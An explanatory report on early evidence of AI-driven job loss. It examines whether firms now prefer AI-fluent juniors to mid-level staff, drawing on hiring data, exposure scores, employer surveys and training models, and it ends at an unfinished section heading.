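# Early signs of job loss from AI: junior and mid-level hiring, and the limits of the data

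## Jobs, hires and exposure to AI: the basic quantities

Economists have been asking with some urgency whether artificial intelligence (AI) eliminates jobs, and whose jobs it eliminates first, since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and offices began to use software that writes text and code on request. The early signs conflict. Employers blame AI for a growing number of the job cuts they announce, but *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job loss in the payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. It did find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. However, some employers and engineers say that AI makes them prefer juniors who are fluent in the new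 tools to mid-level staff, which ought to increase junior employment.

Most of these statements could be true together, because they concern different quantities.

### Stocks and flows

The number of people who hold a given kind of job is a stock. Two flows change it: hires and separations, a term that covers quits, layoffs and retirements alike. Over any period,

employment at the end = employment at the start + hires − separations.

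Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, of whom 20 quit in an ordinary year. If it hires 20 replacements, the group stays at 100. If AI tools now do part of the work and the firm hires only 8, the year ends with 100 + 8 − 20 = 88 analysts. The next year about 18 of the 88 quit, the firm again hires 8, and the count falls to 78. The firm has lost more than a fifth of its junior posts in two years without dismissing anyone, and separations have fallen from 20 to 18. A second firm of the same size could reach 88 in one year by hiring its usual 20 and dismissing 12 people on top of the 20 who quit (100 + 20 − 32). Both firms would have 88 analysts at the end of the first year, so headcount alone cannot show which one dismissed people.

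Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also note that in US data on young workers, a hiring freeze, a failure to replace people who leave, and dismissals can all produce the same number of people employed. These affect workers very differently, since a freeze shuts out job seekers, while dismissals hit people who already have a job.

Meng and Chen also add a term to the identity because people can enter or leave an age group without a hire or separation. A worker who turns 26 leaves the 22-to-25 group even if she keeps the same job. Promotion has the same effect on ranks. When a junior employee moves up, the junior rank shrinks and the next one grows, but the firm's total employment doesn't change. Few data sets record rank, so many studies use age as a stand-in. This works fairly well for most 23-year-olds but poorly for a 45-year-old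 who has just changed careers.

Someone who starts and leaves a job within the same quarter adds one hire and one separation but does not change employment at the quarter's end. Meng and Chen found that including these short jobs changes how much of the relative decline in young workers' employment is attributed to weaker hiring and how much to higher separations. A claim that AI works "through hiring rather than firing" therefore depends partly on how hires and separations are defined.

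### Four meanings of "job loss"

A headline about jobs lost to AI may refer to dismissals, to posts left unfilled after someone quit for ordinary reasons, or to jobs never created because a growing firm managed the extra work without hiring more staff. It may also refer to slower employment growth than in comparable jobs, which can happen while employment is rising. If one group of occupations grows by 2 percent while similar occupations grow by 10 percent, employment in the slower group ends up about 7 percent below where the faster pace would have put it, though more people work there than before. The 19 percent gap among young workers is this kind of comparison.

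Only a dismissal produces someone whom statisticians can count as having lost a job. When someone quits and the firm leaves the vacancy unfilled, the person who left often already has another job. When a firm never creates a job, someone misses out on an offer, but neither the firm nor the applicant can tell who would have been hired. Slower growth describes a whole group and may result from any mixture of dismissals, unfilled vacancies and jobs never created.

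In *Working with AI* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory report few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to Neely's commentary, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026), two-thirds of the companies had cut back on hiring because of AI, while only two described a worker losing a job because the company abolished the post. Most of the reductions were jobs never created, at firms that planned to grow with the staff they had. About a third were posts left empty after a resignation. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after it set an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. The exact shares deserve little weight, because the companies are Anthropic's own customers and managers have some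 reason to describe the reductions as painless. The examples are still useful because they show reductions that a list of layoffs would miss.

Hiring into an occupation can weaken for some time while the unemployment rate for that occupation stays flat. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic explain why in a March 2026 report on AI's labor market impacts. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their previous job. A graduate who has never worked and cannot find a job as a programmer is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer. If she goes back to college or stops looking for work, she is not counted as unemployed at all.

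Displacement is a fall in a group's employment relative to what it would have been without AI, whether through dismissals or through hires that are never made. It is hard to identify because nobody can observe that level of employment without AI. Slower growth in some occupations is displacement only if AI caused the slowdown.

### Exposure and adoption

To look for an effect of AI, researchers need to know which jobs it could plausibly affect. AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. AI adoption is actual use by a firm or a worker. Work can be highly exposed without any adoption. For example, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for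 a human check can all hold back adoption. Most large studies still rely on exposure because nearly every worker in the data has an occupation that can be scored, while records of who uses AI are scarce.

The score that Eloundou and colleagues built starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, sorted the work into three classes. A task has direct exposure if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. It has exposure through tools if halving the time would require extra software built on top of the model. Otherwise it has none. The version of the score that most later studies use, called β, gives direct exposure full weight and exposure through tools half weight:

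β = share of tasks with direct exposure + 0.5 × share with exposure through tools.

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them directly exposed and four exposed through tools, gets 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In the real calculation, tasks that O\*NET marks as core count double. The half weight reflects the extra investment the software would need. By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 if exposure through tools is given no weight, 0.30 with half weight and 0.46 with full weight. Human raters and GPT-4 gave the same label about two-thirds of the time.

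A high β does not show whether AI will raise or lower employment in an occupation. If an accountant can finish a set of books in half the time, her firm may need half as many accountants, or it may cut prices and take on twice as many clients. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not separate these outcomes and that they do not forecast adoption. Their ratings also describe the models of early 2023, and fewer tasks would surely count as "no exposure" now.

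In *AI and jobs*, a review of such measures, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that the scores treat the existing list of tasks as fixed, whereas an important technology tends to change how a firm organizes work. A new process may make a task unnecessary even if AI never performs it, and the task's score would then not indicate the risk to the worker who did it. The scores also leave out wages, prices and the cost of installing the technology. The review concludes that researchers do not agree on what a high score means for the worker, who might face dismissal, retraining or different work.

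The Anthropic Economic Index is based on how people use Claude. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Claude to match each of a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the closest O\*NET task. They then sorted the conversations by how the person and the model divided the work. A conversation counts as automating if the person hands over a whole task or pastes in one error message after another until the code runs. It counts as augmenting if the person refines a draft with the model, asks for an explanation or has their own work checked. They classified 43 percent of conversations as automating and 57 percent as augmenting.

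This is a much closer measure of adoption than β, but it covers only one company's product, and the researchers see only the conversation. They don't know the user's occupation, so a dieter's question about protein may be counted as a dietitian's task. They also don't know what the user did with the answer, so someone who spent the afternoon rewriting the AI's draft looks the same in the transcript as someone who automated the task.

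The split between automating and augmenting use also depends heavily on which channel is sampled. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 77 percent of transcripts from businesses that build Claude into their own software were automating, compared with nearly half of conversations in the chat product. The shares also change over time. The trade news site PPC Land reported that by February 2026 augmenting use had risen slightly to 53 percent of chat conversations, while automation in the business channel had fallen sharply, apparently in part because of how the index classifies workflows. These differences matter for the payroll research because Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into automating and augmenting for their main results with the index's March 2025 release, which contains only consumer chats. They also report results with later releases that add business use.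 In its June 2026 edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because many sessions are now long tasks that the model carries out largely alone.

Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two approaches into a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude's users do it often enough for work. They give automated use full weight and augmenting use half weight, and weight each task by its share of working time. The results are far lower than the theoretical ones. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of the work is within reach of language models as measured by β, while observed exposure is 33 percent. Observed exposure is 75 percent for computer programmers alone and zero for 30 percent of US workers.

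Meng and Chen warn that the half weights in the two scores are unrelated. A task gets a half in β if it needs extra software, and in observed exposure if a person stays involved. Observed exposure also uses the Eloundou ratings as a filter, so it is not an independent measure. Finding the same result with both scores is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

The worst limitation of both scores for comparing junior and mid-level staff is that they are assigned to whole occupations. A software developer in her first job gets the same score as one with eight years' experience, even if AI can do most of the first developer's tasks and few of the second's. Some evidence suggests that the difference is real. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people in their first year of work estimated that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than people with at least 15 years'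 experience did, by about 10 percentage points. The respondents were frequent users of one product and nearly a third of them worked in computing, so the figure may not hold for other workers.

### Where the numbers come from

Each kind of data covers part of the identity, and at its own speed.

| Kind of data | What it counts | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey (in the US, the CPS) | People in work, unemployed or outside the labor force, with age and occupation | Monthly, within weeks |
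| Administrative records (in the US, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, QWI) | Jobs, hires and separations from employers' records, by industry, state and age | Quarterly, more than half a year late |
| Payroll records (such as those of the payroll firm ADP) | Paid jobs at the processor's client firms, with job title and age | Monthly data, about two months late in recent research |
| Online résumés | Jobs that people list on their own profiles, with titles and dates | Continuously, but only once people update their profiles |
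| Job postings | Vacancies that employers advertise, whether or not they fill them | Within days |
| Layoff announcements | Cuts that employers say they will make, sometimes with a reason | Within days, with monthly tallies |

The sources available soonest, such as job advertisements, are also the least direct measures of jobs. An advertisement only states an intention to hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI may lead employers to post more vacancies they have little intention of filling.

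The delays also mean that studies published within months of each other cover different periods. Meng and Chen, writing in November 2026, had household survey data through September 2026 (except October 2025, when there was no survey), but their administrative records stopped at the end of 2025. The payroll series that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in August ran to June. If the gap among young workers is still widening, as they report, a slower source will show a smaller gap simply because its data end earlier.

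## The claim that firms prefer AI-native juniors to mid-level staff

In February 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks and the software author Martin Fowler invited about 50 engineers, researchers and technology leaders to a retreat in Utah on the future of software development. *The future of software engineering* (2026), which summarizes the discussions, describes junior developers as "more profitable than they have ever been", contrary to the common view that AI makes them unnecessary. It argues that AI tools help juniors become net contributors sooner, that juniors use the tools better than senior engineers because they have no old habits to unlearn, and that hiring them lets a firm benefit if they become more productive later. "The real concern" was mid-level engineers who started their careers during the decade-long hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals they now need. They make up the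 bulk of the industry, and participants acknowledged that no organization had yet worked out how to retrain them.

*The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026), a newsletter article for software engineers, reports the same worry. According to the article, engineering leaders often say in private that AI is leaving mid-career engineers behind, since new graduates get more out of the tools and seniors have more experience. This is weak confirmation, because Orosz attended the Utah retreat and may have heard the worry from the same people. The retreat's rules also kept speakers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many participants agreed or what they had seen at their own firms.

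This section's heading claims that, for the same money, a firm now gets more from a junior who learned the job with AI tools from the start (an AI-native worker) than from a mid-level employee, and therefore gives juniors posts that mid-level staff would once have filled. Neither source goes that far. A junior developer can be worth more than a junior was in 2022 and still be worth less than a mid-level colleague. The claim is also about proportions, which can shift without any extra junior hiring. About 20 engineering leaders told Orosz that their teams are shrinking, at one company from between six and ten people to three or four. If a team of eight shrinks to four and keeps its two juniors, the junior share doubles from 25 to 50 percent.

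### What employers announced and what they did

IBM is the main example of an employer that says it wants more juniors. In February 2026 it announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* reports that the hiring covers all its business units, from software to marketing. AI can now do most of what entry-level staff did two or three years ago, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*. IBM also rewrote the jobs so that junior developers write less routine code and spend more time with customers, while junior human-resources staff step in when a chatbot gives a poor answer.

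LaMoreaux said IBM was expanding its hiring so that it would have experienced staff in three to five years. Without new entrants, she said, "the well simply dries up". Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce* likewise describes the hiring as a way to avoid a later shortage of mid-level employees. IBM is therefore a poor example of a firm that prefers juniors to mid-level staff, because it is hiring juniors to meet its future need for mid-level staff.

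IBM's actual hiring is also hard to verify. Constantz's *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era*, published by Bloomberg, reports that the company declined to give figures, and outsiders cannot check a tripling without knowing the starting number. A few months earlier, IBM's chief executive had promised to hire more graduates, and within days the company began laying off thousands of workers, according to Fore's *IBM's CEO admits Gen Z's hiring nightmare is real* (2025). IBM repeated the hiring plan in the summer of 2026, after poor preliminary results had cut its market value by at least $67 billion, as People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss* describes. Repeating the plan suggests some commitment, but does not show that IBM has carried it out.

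Other announcements are vaguer. IBM's article mentions that the consultancy McKinsey planned to hire 12 percent more people in North America in 2026, but that figure covers hiring at all levels. It also mentions that the outsourcing company Cognizant was recruiting more entry-level staff, including liberal arts graduates, and cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67 percent of chief executives said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. IBM has an interest in collecting such examples, since it was promoting its own plan.

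Evidence from later in 2026 counts against this claim. *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026), a blog post on how to interview junior engineers, reports Anthropic's statement that the junior share of the engineers it hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent since 2025. Unless its total engineering hiring has at least tripled, Anthropic is also hiring a smaller number of junior engineers. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports research showing that startups built around AI hire 15 percent fewer entry-level staff than comparable startups. If fluency with AI tools made juniors better value than experienced engineers, that should show first in hiring at these firms.

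### The four premises

The argument for preferring juniors holds only if AI raises novices' output more than experienced workers', juniors cost less and adopt the tools faster, and mid-level work consists largely of well-specified implementation that AI agents can now do.

The evidence that AI helps novices most comes mainly from studies of earlier tools. In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI chat assistant, before ChatGPT existed. Agents who had the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour than those still waiting for it. Novices resolved about a third more, while the most experienced agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Experiments with writers and consultants in 2023 also found large productivity gains.

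These assistants made suggestions, and a person did the work. Current agents carry out long tasks largely alone, which may reverse the pattern. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) summarizes theoretical work by Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI that cannot act autonomously mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, and autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Roughly, an assistant gives novices answers they could not have found themselves, while an agent requires someone who can direct it and notice its mistakes.

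Some recent data fit that prediction. Participants at the Utah retreat discussed figures from 500 companies on staff engineers, a rank above senior at many firms. Staff engineers use AI tools less often than juniors do, but save more time per week when they use them. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and staff engineers may have more time-consuming work to hand over. The figures are still evidence against the premise for current tools in software firms, but they leave out mid-level engineers, the group the claim is about.

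Juniors have lower salaries, but a firm's hiring choice also depends on how much work each person does. Suppose a junior earns $60,000 a year and completes 5 tasks a month, while an experienced colleague earns $120,000 and completes 10. Each task costs the firm $1,000 in either case. If AI raises the junior's output to 8 tasks a month and the colleague's to 11, the cost per task falls to $625 for the junior and about $909 for the colleague. If salaries stayed the same, the firm would save money by replacing experienced staff with juniors, which is consistent with the claim.

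Salaries would probably not stay unchanged, however. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that employ both juniors and seniors and must complete a fixed number of tasks. In their model, competition moves pay until

senior pay ÷ junior pay = senior output ÷ junior output,

at which point a task costs the same whoever does it and the firm has no reason to prefer either group. When AI makes juniors more productive, the pay gap narrows and the seniors keep their jobs.

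In the same model, a firm can stop hiring juniors for a while even though they gain far more from AI than experienced workers do. Take a firm with 100 tasks, five experienced workers and ten juniors, with the outputs given above. Before AI, each group does 50 tasks. Afterwards the experienced workers do 55, and the firm needs only six juniors for the other 45. Friebel and colleagues find that the old ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns, because seniors retire and firms need juniors to replace them. My example depends heavily on the fixed number of tasks, since a firm with growing demand might keep all ten juniors. The model's main results, however, also hold in a version with more flexible production.

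Adoption is the premise with the most direct support, since juniors in the 500-company data use the tools more often. But their lead may not last, because 92 percent of developers already use an AI coding assistant at least once a month, according to data Orosz reports from DX, a company that measures developer productivity. Once nearly everyone has the tools, how well people use them matters more than whether they use them. In an IBM (2026) survey of human-resources chiefs, 71 percent named the ability to supervise, validate and override AI output as the most essential skill in the workforce. Only 29 percent of employees ranked judgment as important. Checking an agent's work requires knowing what good work looks like, and experienced staff usually know this better.

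The premise about mid-level work starts from an observation at the Utah retreat. Many developers took jobs turning "pre-digested tickets" (small, fully specified requests) into working code, and that work is disappearing. Participants saw supervision growing in its place, with engineers splitting a problem into pieces that an agent can handle, deciding how far to trust the results, catching errors that look plausible and keeping the whole system coherent.

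The observation was about developers in general, though, and juniors probably do at least as much ticket work as mid-level staff. According to the retreat summary, experienced engineers often have the supervisory skills. If agents take over well-specified implementation, juniors should be affected first. The premise is more plausible for people who spent years on tickets and never learned to design a system.

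A second retreat, in Switzerland in June 2026, gives that narrower version some support. In Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), the organizers identify engineers with seven to ten years' experience as the group under the most strain, because models now often exceed the skills they spent a decade mastering. They describe emotional strain and a loss of identity, but do not say that firms are replacing these engineers with juniors. It is also unclear whether these engineers are mid-level, since *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) counts software engineers with six years' experience as senior.

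### The rival account: AI complements experience

The opposite prediction rests on the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge consists of rules and procedures that people can write down in manuals and textbooks. Tacit knowledge consists of skills and insights that are hard to put into words and that people mostly pick up by working beside someone who has them. New graduates bring mainly codified knowledge, which is also what a language model can most easily learn from text. If AI replaces codified knowledge and makes tacit knowledge more useful, an experienced worker with AI can do the work she once needed juniors for.

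In March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed eight students or recent graduates and six senior software engineers in South Korea. They found that tasks that used to go to newcomers, such as minor bug fixes, now stay with a senior engineer and an AI tool. The sample is small and drawn from the researchers' own networks, so it cannot show how common this is, but the interviews describe one way junior work can disappear without anyone deciding to eliminate it.

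Ide models how automating routine tasks affects learning. In the model, each person is first a novice and then an expert. An expert needs several novices for the routine tasks that machines cannot do, and each novice ends up with the skill of the expert she worked for. Suppose the best expert employs ten novices and automation cuts that to six. The other four find work with a less skilled expert. Output rises at once, because machines do the routine tasks better and another expert can now produce. But the next generation has six people with the best expert's skill instead of ten, and growth can slow. Total entry-level employment need not fall in this model, so a healthy number of junior jobs would not rule out this loss of skill. Automation could also have the opposite effect if it saved experts so much time that they took on more projects and more novices. Ide judges that the early evidence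 fits displacement better.

Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when it is still worthwhile for a firm to train anyone. Trainees usually cannot pay for their training, so they do menial work for less than it is worth. AI now does much of that work almost for free. But it may also make fully trained workers more productive, which gives trainees more to learn and makes them more valuable later in training. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling.

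The outcome depends on a ratio: the output of a fully trained worker divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If it exceeds e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. A simplified version of the bargain shows where that number comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time with what she has learned. To keep her, the firm must teach her fast enough that her output grows at the interest rate r. If she starts at output s and finishes at output F, training lasts ln(F/s)/r years, and its value to the firm is

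value of training = s × ln(F/s) / r.

A higher starting point makes a junior more useful from the first day but leaves the firm less knowledge to offer in return for her work. The value is greatest when F/s = e.

Suppose a trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year and the interest rate is 10 percent. The firm would like its trainees to start at about $110,000 and stay for ten years. If AI can do any work worth less than $100,000, that plan still works. If that threshold rises to $270,000, training shrinks to about one year and loses roughly three-quarters of its value to the firm. But if AI also triples the trained lawyer's output to $900,000, the ratio of that output to the threshold is back above e (about 2.7), which is high enough for ten years of training. In the model, whether junior hiring collapses therefore depends on how much AI can do alone and how much it raises a trained lawyer's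 output, and few firms measure either.

A firm might train juniors at a loss because it will need experienced staff later, as IBM says it does. But a competitor can hire them away once they have learned the job. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms used to avoid this problem by earning money from juniors' work during the training. For example, a law firm billed clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. IBM's approach makes more sense where much of the knowledge is specific to the company, because rivals gain less from poaching.

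Discussion at the second Thoughtworks retreat had also moved closer to this account. Most participants agreed that developers who work with agents need to know what good software looks like, which would explain why senior engineers thrive. In at least six sessions, people worried that juniors will never develop that judgment if seniors work only with agents. Some teams were already trying to prevent this by having a senior lead the design discussion while juniors write the prompts. As in Utah, these were the impressions of invited practitioners.

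### What executives and managers plan

Surveys of employers mostly support the rival account. *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Kreacic, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 415 chief executives, conducted between January and March 2026 for the research arm of the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange. Over the next one to two years, 43 percent planned to shift their workforce away from junior roles, up from 17 percent in 2025, and 33 percent planned to shift toward mid-level roles. Bloomberg's May article on the survey, *AI poised to tilt job market leverage toward older workers* (Swezey, 2026), reported that only 17 percent planned a larger share of juniors and called IBM an apparent outlier.

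The 2025 survey had only 165 respondents, but Kreacic and colleagues found the same trend when they compared similar groups of listed companies across the two years. The question was about the mix of ranks, so a firm could add junior jobs even as their share of its workforce fell. That is unlikely at most of these firms, since 74 percent of the executives planned to freeze or cut total headcount. The results are hard to reconcile with the Teneo survey that IBM cites, and the difference shows how much survey answers can depend on the question and on who responds.

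Among companies that reported the largest financial returns from AI, 24 percent were shifting toward junior roles and 50 percent were shifting away from them. Among companies still struggling to see returns, 17 percent were shifting toward junior roles. Oliver Wyman's press release *CEOs Convert Disruption Into Competitive Advantage* (2026) cites the 24 percent as a sign that AI raises the value of entry-level talent, but omits the 50 percent. The high-return group made up only 12 percent of the sample, or about 50 companies, so the 24 percent amounts to roughly a dozen.

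Chief executives may not know much about individual hiring decisions. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) gave managers at 1,435 German firms a more specific choice in the summer of 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. For about half the managers, chosen at random, the work was standardized, such as data maintenance or recurring customer enquiries. For the rest, it required judgment and knowledge of context, such as individual recommendations to customers. Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

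The average was 3.2 for standardized work and 0.54 points lower for complex work. Managers rated human review as highly important for both, and slightly more so for complex work. The type of work therefore affects whether managers see AI as a substitute for a junior, which supports IBM's decision to rewrite its entry-level jobs around judgment and customers. The experiment does not show that managers would choose a junior over a mid-level employee, because it did not offer that choice.

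Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany also asked managers how AI would affect their firm's hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect. For entry-level staff, 31.3 percent expected less hiring and 5.5 percent expected more. For experienced staff, the figures were 24.9 and 10.1 percent. Rost and Stephany had wrongly predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced staff. For both groups, more managers expected AI to reduce hiring than to increase it, and the gap was wider for entry-level staff.

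These are forecasts about a hypothetical or future decision, and business conditions seem to affect them. Among firms with falling revenue, 41.9 percent expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 percent of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Some managers may be attributing to AI a cut they would make anyway.

### What each account predicts

Both accounts could be partly right. A firm might hire fewer juniors overall but require those it hires to be fluent with AI. It might also lose interest in mid-level engineers who mainly implement other people's specifications, but compete for those who can supervise agents. The formal models have only two ranks, so they do not show what happens to mid-level staff. The table therefore gives relative changes, which researchers studying hiring by rank can compare with what firms did.

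| Rank | Hiring if firms prefer AI-native juniors | Pay if firms prefer AI-native juniors | Hiring if AI complements experience | Pay if AI complements experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Rises relative to mid-level | Rises relative to mid-level | Falls relative to experienced staff, most of all for standardized work | Falls relative to experienced staff |
| Mid-level | Falls relative to junior | Falls relative to junior | Rises relative to junior where the work needs judgment | Rises relative to junior where the work needs judgment |
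| Senior | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Rises relative to junior | Rises relative to junior |

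## How a shift from mid-level to junior hiring could be detected

To test the predictions in the table above, researchers need to know the rank of each person a firm hires. They usually have to infer it from age, pay, tenure, job title, or the years of experience the employer requires.

### Stand-ins for rank

Age is the easiest measure of seniority to obtain, but it misleads when people change careers. Tenure, the time someone has spent with their current employer, is somewhat useful for existing staff but not for new hires, because everyone hired from outside starts at zero, even a senior engineer.

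Job titles are closer to what firms mean by rank, but firms use them inconsistently. A "senior engineer" at a ten-person startup may have less experience than an "engineer" at a bank. The years of experience required for a vacancy may differ from the experience of the person hired. An employer with plenty of applicants can also raise the requirement from one year to three, so a job with the same duties is no longer counted as entry-level.

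Pay is an imperfect measure of rank because it also reflects location and industry. If AI lowered mid-level pay, researchers who used pay to assign rank would count some mid-level jobs as junior and find a shift between ranks that never happened.

The stand-ins for seniority differ most in unusual cases, such as a former teacher who starts a first software job at 35, a 25-year-old with the title "senior engineer", and a junior post for which the employer now wants skills it used to expect of senior staff.

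| Stand-in | Former teacher, 35, first software job | "Senior engineer", 25 | Junior post that now demands senior skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Mid-career | Young | Depends on who gets the job |
| Tenure | Junior | Junior, if she joined recently | Junior |
| Job title | Junior | Senior | Junior |
| Years of experience demanded | Junior | Probably junior or mid-level | Junior, if the employer still asks for two years or less |
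| Pay | Probably junior | Depends on whether a raise came with the title | Above junior, if the firm pays for the extra skills |

Age is the only measure that misclassifies the former teacher. The 25-year-old's age and title conflict, so a researcher would have to know her duties to classify her. The last case is the hardest because the content of the job has changed, and pay is the only measure that might reflect the change.

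Combining several stand-ins for seniority reduces the errors. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses seniority levels from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online résumés. Revelio calculates separate scores from a person's current job, work history and age, then averages them to assign one of seven levels, from entry level to senior executive. The former teacher's title would lower her score and her age would raise it, so she might be placed one level too high, but probably not three. Because the levels depend partly on age, results by seniority in these data are not fully independent of results by age.

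### Junior jobs that demand senior skills

The largest attempt to measure the last case in the table is PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), an analysis of more than a billion job postings. PwC advises companies on AI and on reorganizing work, so it has a commercial interest in finding that jobs need redesigning. The report's results on entry-level skills come from US postings, and it counts a job as entry-level if the employer asks for no more than two years' experience.

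In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 52 percent of the skills newly required in entry-level jobs were ones employers had previously wanted from experienced staff, such as people management, mentorship and stakeholder management. In the least exposed quarter, the figure was 7 percent. PwC also split the most exposed entry-level jobs into those that had started requiring such skills, which it calls "seniorised", and the rest. Between 2019 and 2025, postings for the seniorised jobs rose 35 percent, while those for the others fell 10 percent.

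The growth figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the definition depends on raw counts. A skill is new to an occupation if it had at most five mentions in entry-level postings in 2019 and more than ten in 2025. Suppose two occupations each had 5,000 entry-level postings in 2019, and the share mentioning mentorship rose from 1 to 1.6 in 1,000 in both. Each would start with five mentions. Mentorship would count as new if an occupation grew to 7,000 postings, because it would then have 11 mentions, but not if it shrank to 4,500, because it would have only seven. Growing occupations therefore qualify as seniorised more easily, which would produce some of the difference in growth even if senior skills had no effect on hiring. PwC also describes the cutoff inconsistently, once as more than ten new senior skills and once as at least ten mentions of such a skill.

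The comparison between 52 and 7 percent depends less directly on growth, and it probably reflects some real change in what employers ask for. But it fits both accounts of junior hiring. A firm may be giving AI-fluent juniors work that mid-level staff used to do, as the claim about AI-native workers predicts. Or it may want someone with five years' experience who will accept a junior title and salary. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know who got the job. Dan Priest, PwC's US chief AI officer, acknowledged in *Entry-level work didn’t disappear, PwC finds with ‘seniorization,’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that postings show only how employers' demand is changing.

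### A worked example

Even with perfect information on rank, the choice of statistic matters. Suppose a firm adopts AI and is compared with similar firms that have not. The table shows how many people the adopter and the comparison firms each hired from outside in a year.

| | Junior hires | Mid-level hires | Senior hires | Junior share | Log of junior ÷ mid-level hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
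| AI-adopting firm, before | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 0 |
| AI-adopting firm, after | 30 | 20 | 20 | 43% | 0.41 |
| Comparison firms, before | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 0 |
| Comparison firms, after | 32 | 32 | 16 | 40% | 0 |

The adopting firm's junior hiring fell by a quarter, from 40 to 30, and its mid-level hiring fell by half, while senior hiring held steady. For a graduate looking for work, the drop in junior hires matters most. But hiring also fell by a fifth at the comparison firms, so the adopting firm would probably have hired only about 32 juniors without AI.

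The junior share rose from 40 to 43 percent only because total hiring fell faster than junior hiring, much as in the shrinking software team described earlier. The senior share rose more, from 20 to 29 percent, even though the number of senior hires did not increase.

To isolate the shift between junior and mid-level hiring, a researcher can compare the change in their ratio across firms:

change in ln(junior hires ÷ mid-level hires) at the adopting firm − the same change at comparison firms = [ln(30/20) − ln(40/40)] − [ln(32/32) − ln(40/40)] = 0.41.

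This is a triple difference, because it compares two ranks, two periods and two groups of firms. The logarithm makes equal percentage changes cancel, so a slowdown that cuts hiring at every rank by a fifth does not affect the result. A value of 0.41 means the firm now hires about 1.5 juniors for each mid-level employee, where it would otherwise have hired one.

However, the same 0.41 could come from a firm that hired more juniors or from one that hired fewer mid-level staff. In this example, junior hiring is 6 percent below what the comparison firms suggest (30 instead of 32), and mid-level hiring is 38 percent below (20 instead of 32). The firm has shifted toward juniors only in the sense that it cut junior hiring less. A study that reported the triple difference without the counts could easily lead graduates to think their job prospects had improved.

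One firm's figures would also be weak evidence. If hires are independent random events, the 0.41 has a standard error of about 0.37, even if the comparison firms' figures are exact. A researcher would need to pool about 100 such firms to reduce it to 0.04. Small firms often hire nobody at a given rank, which leaves the ratio undefined. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, the average firm hires seven people a quarter, most of them juniors, so mid-level hiring is hard to study firm by firm even with very large data sets.

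### Why two groups hide the middle

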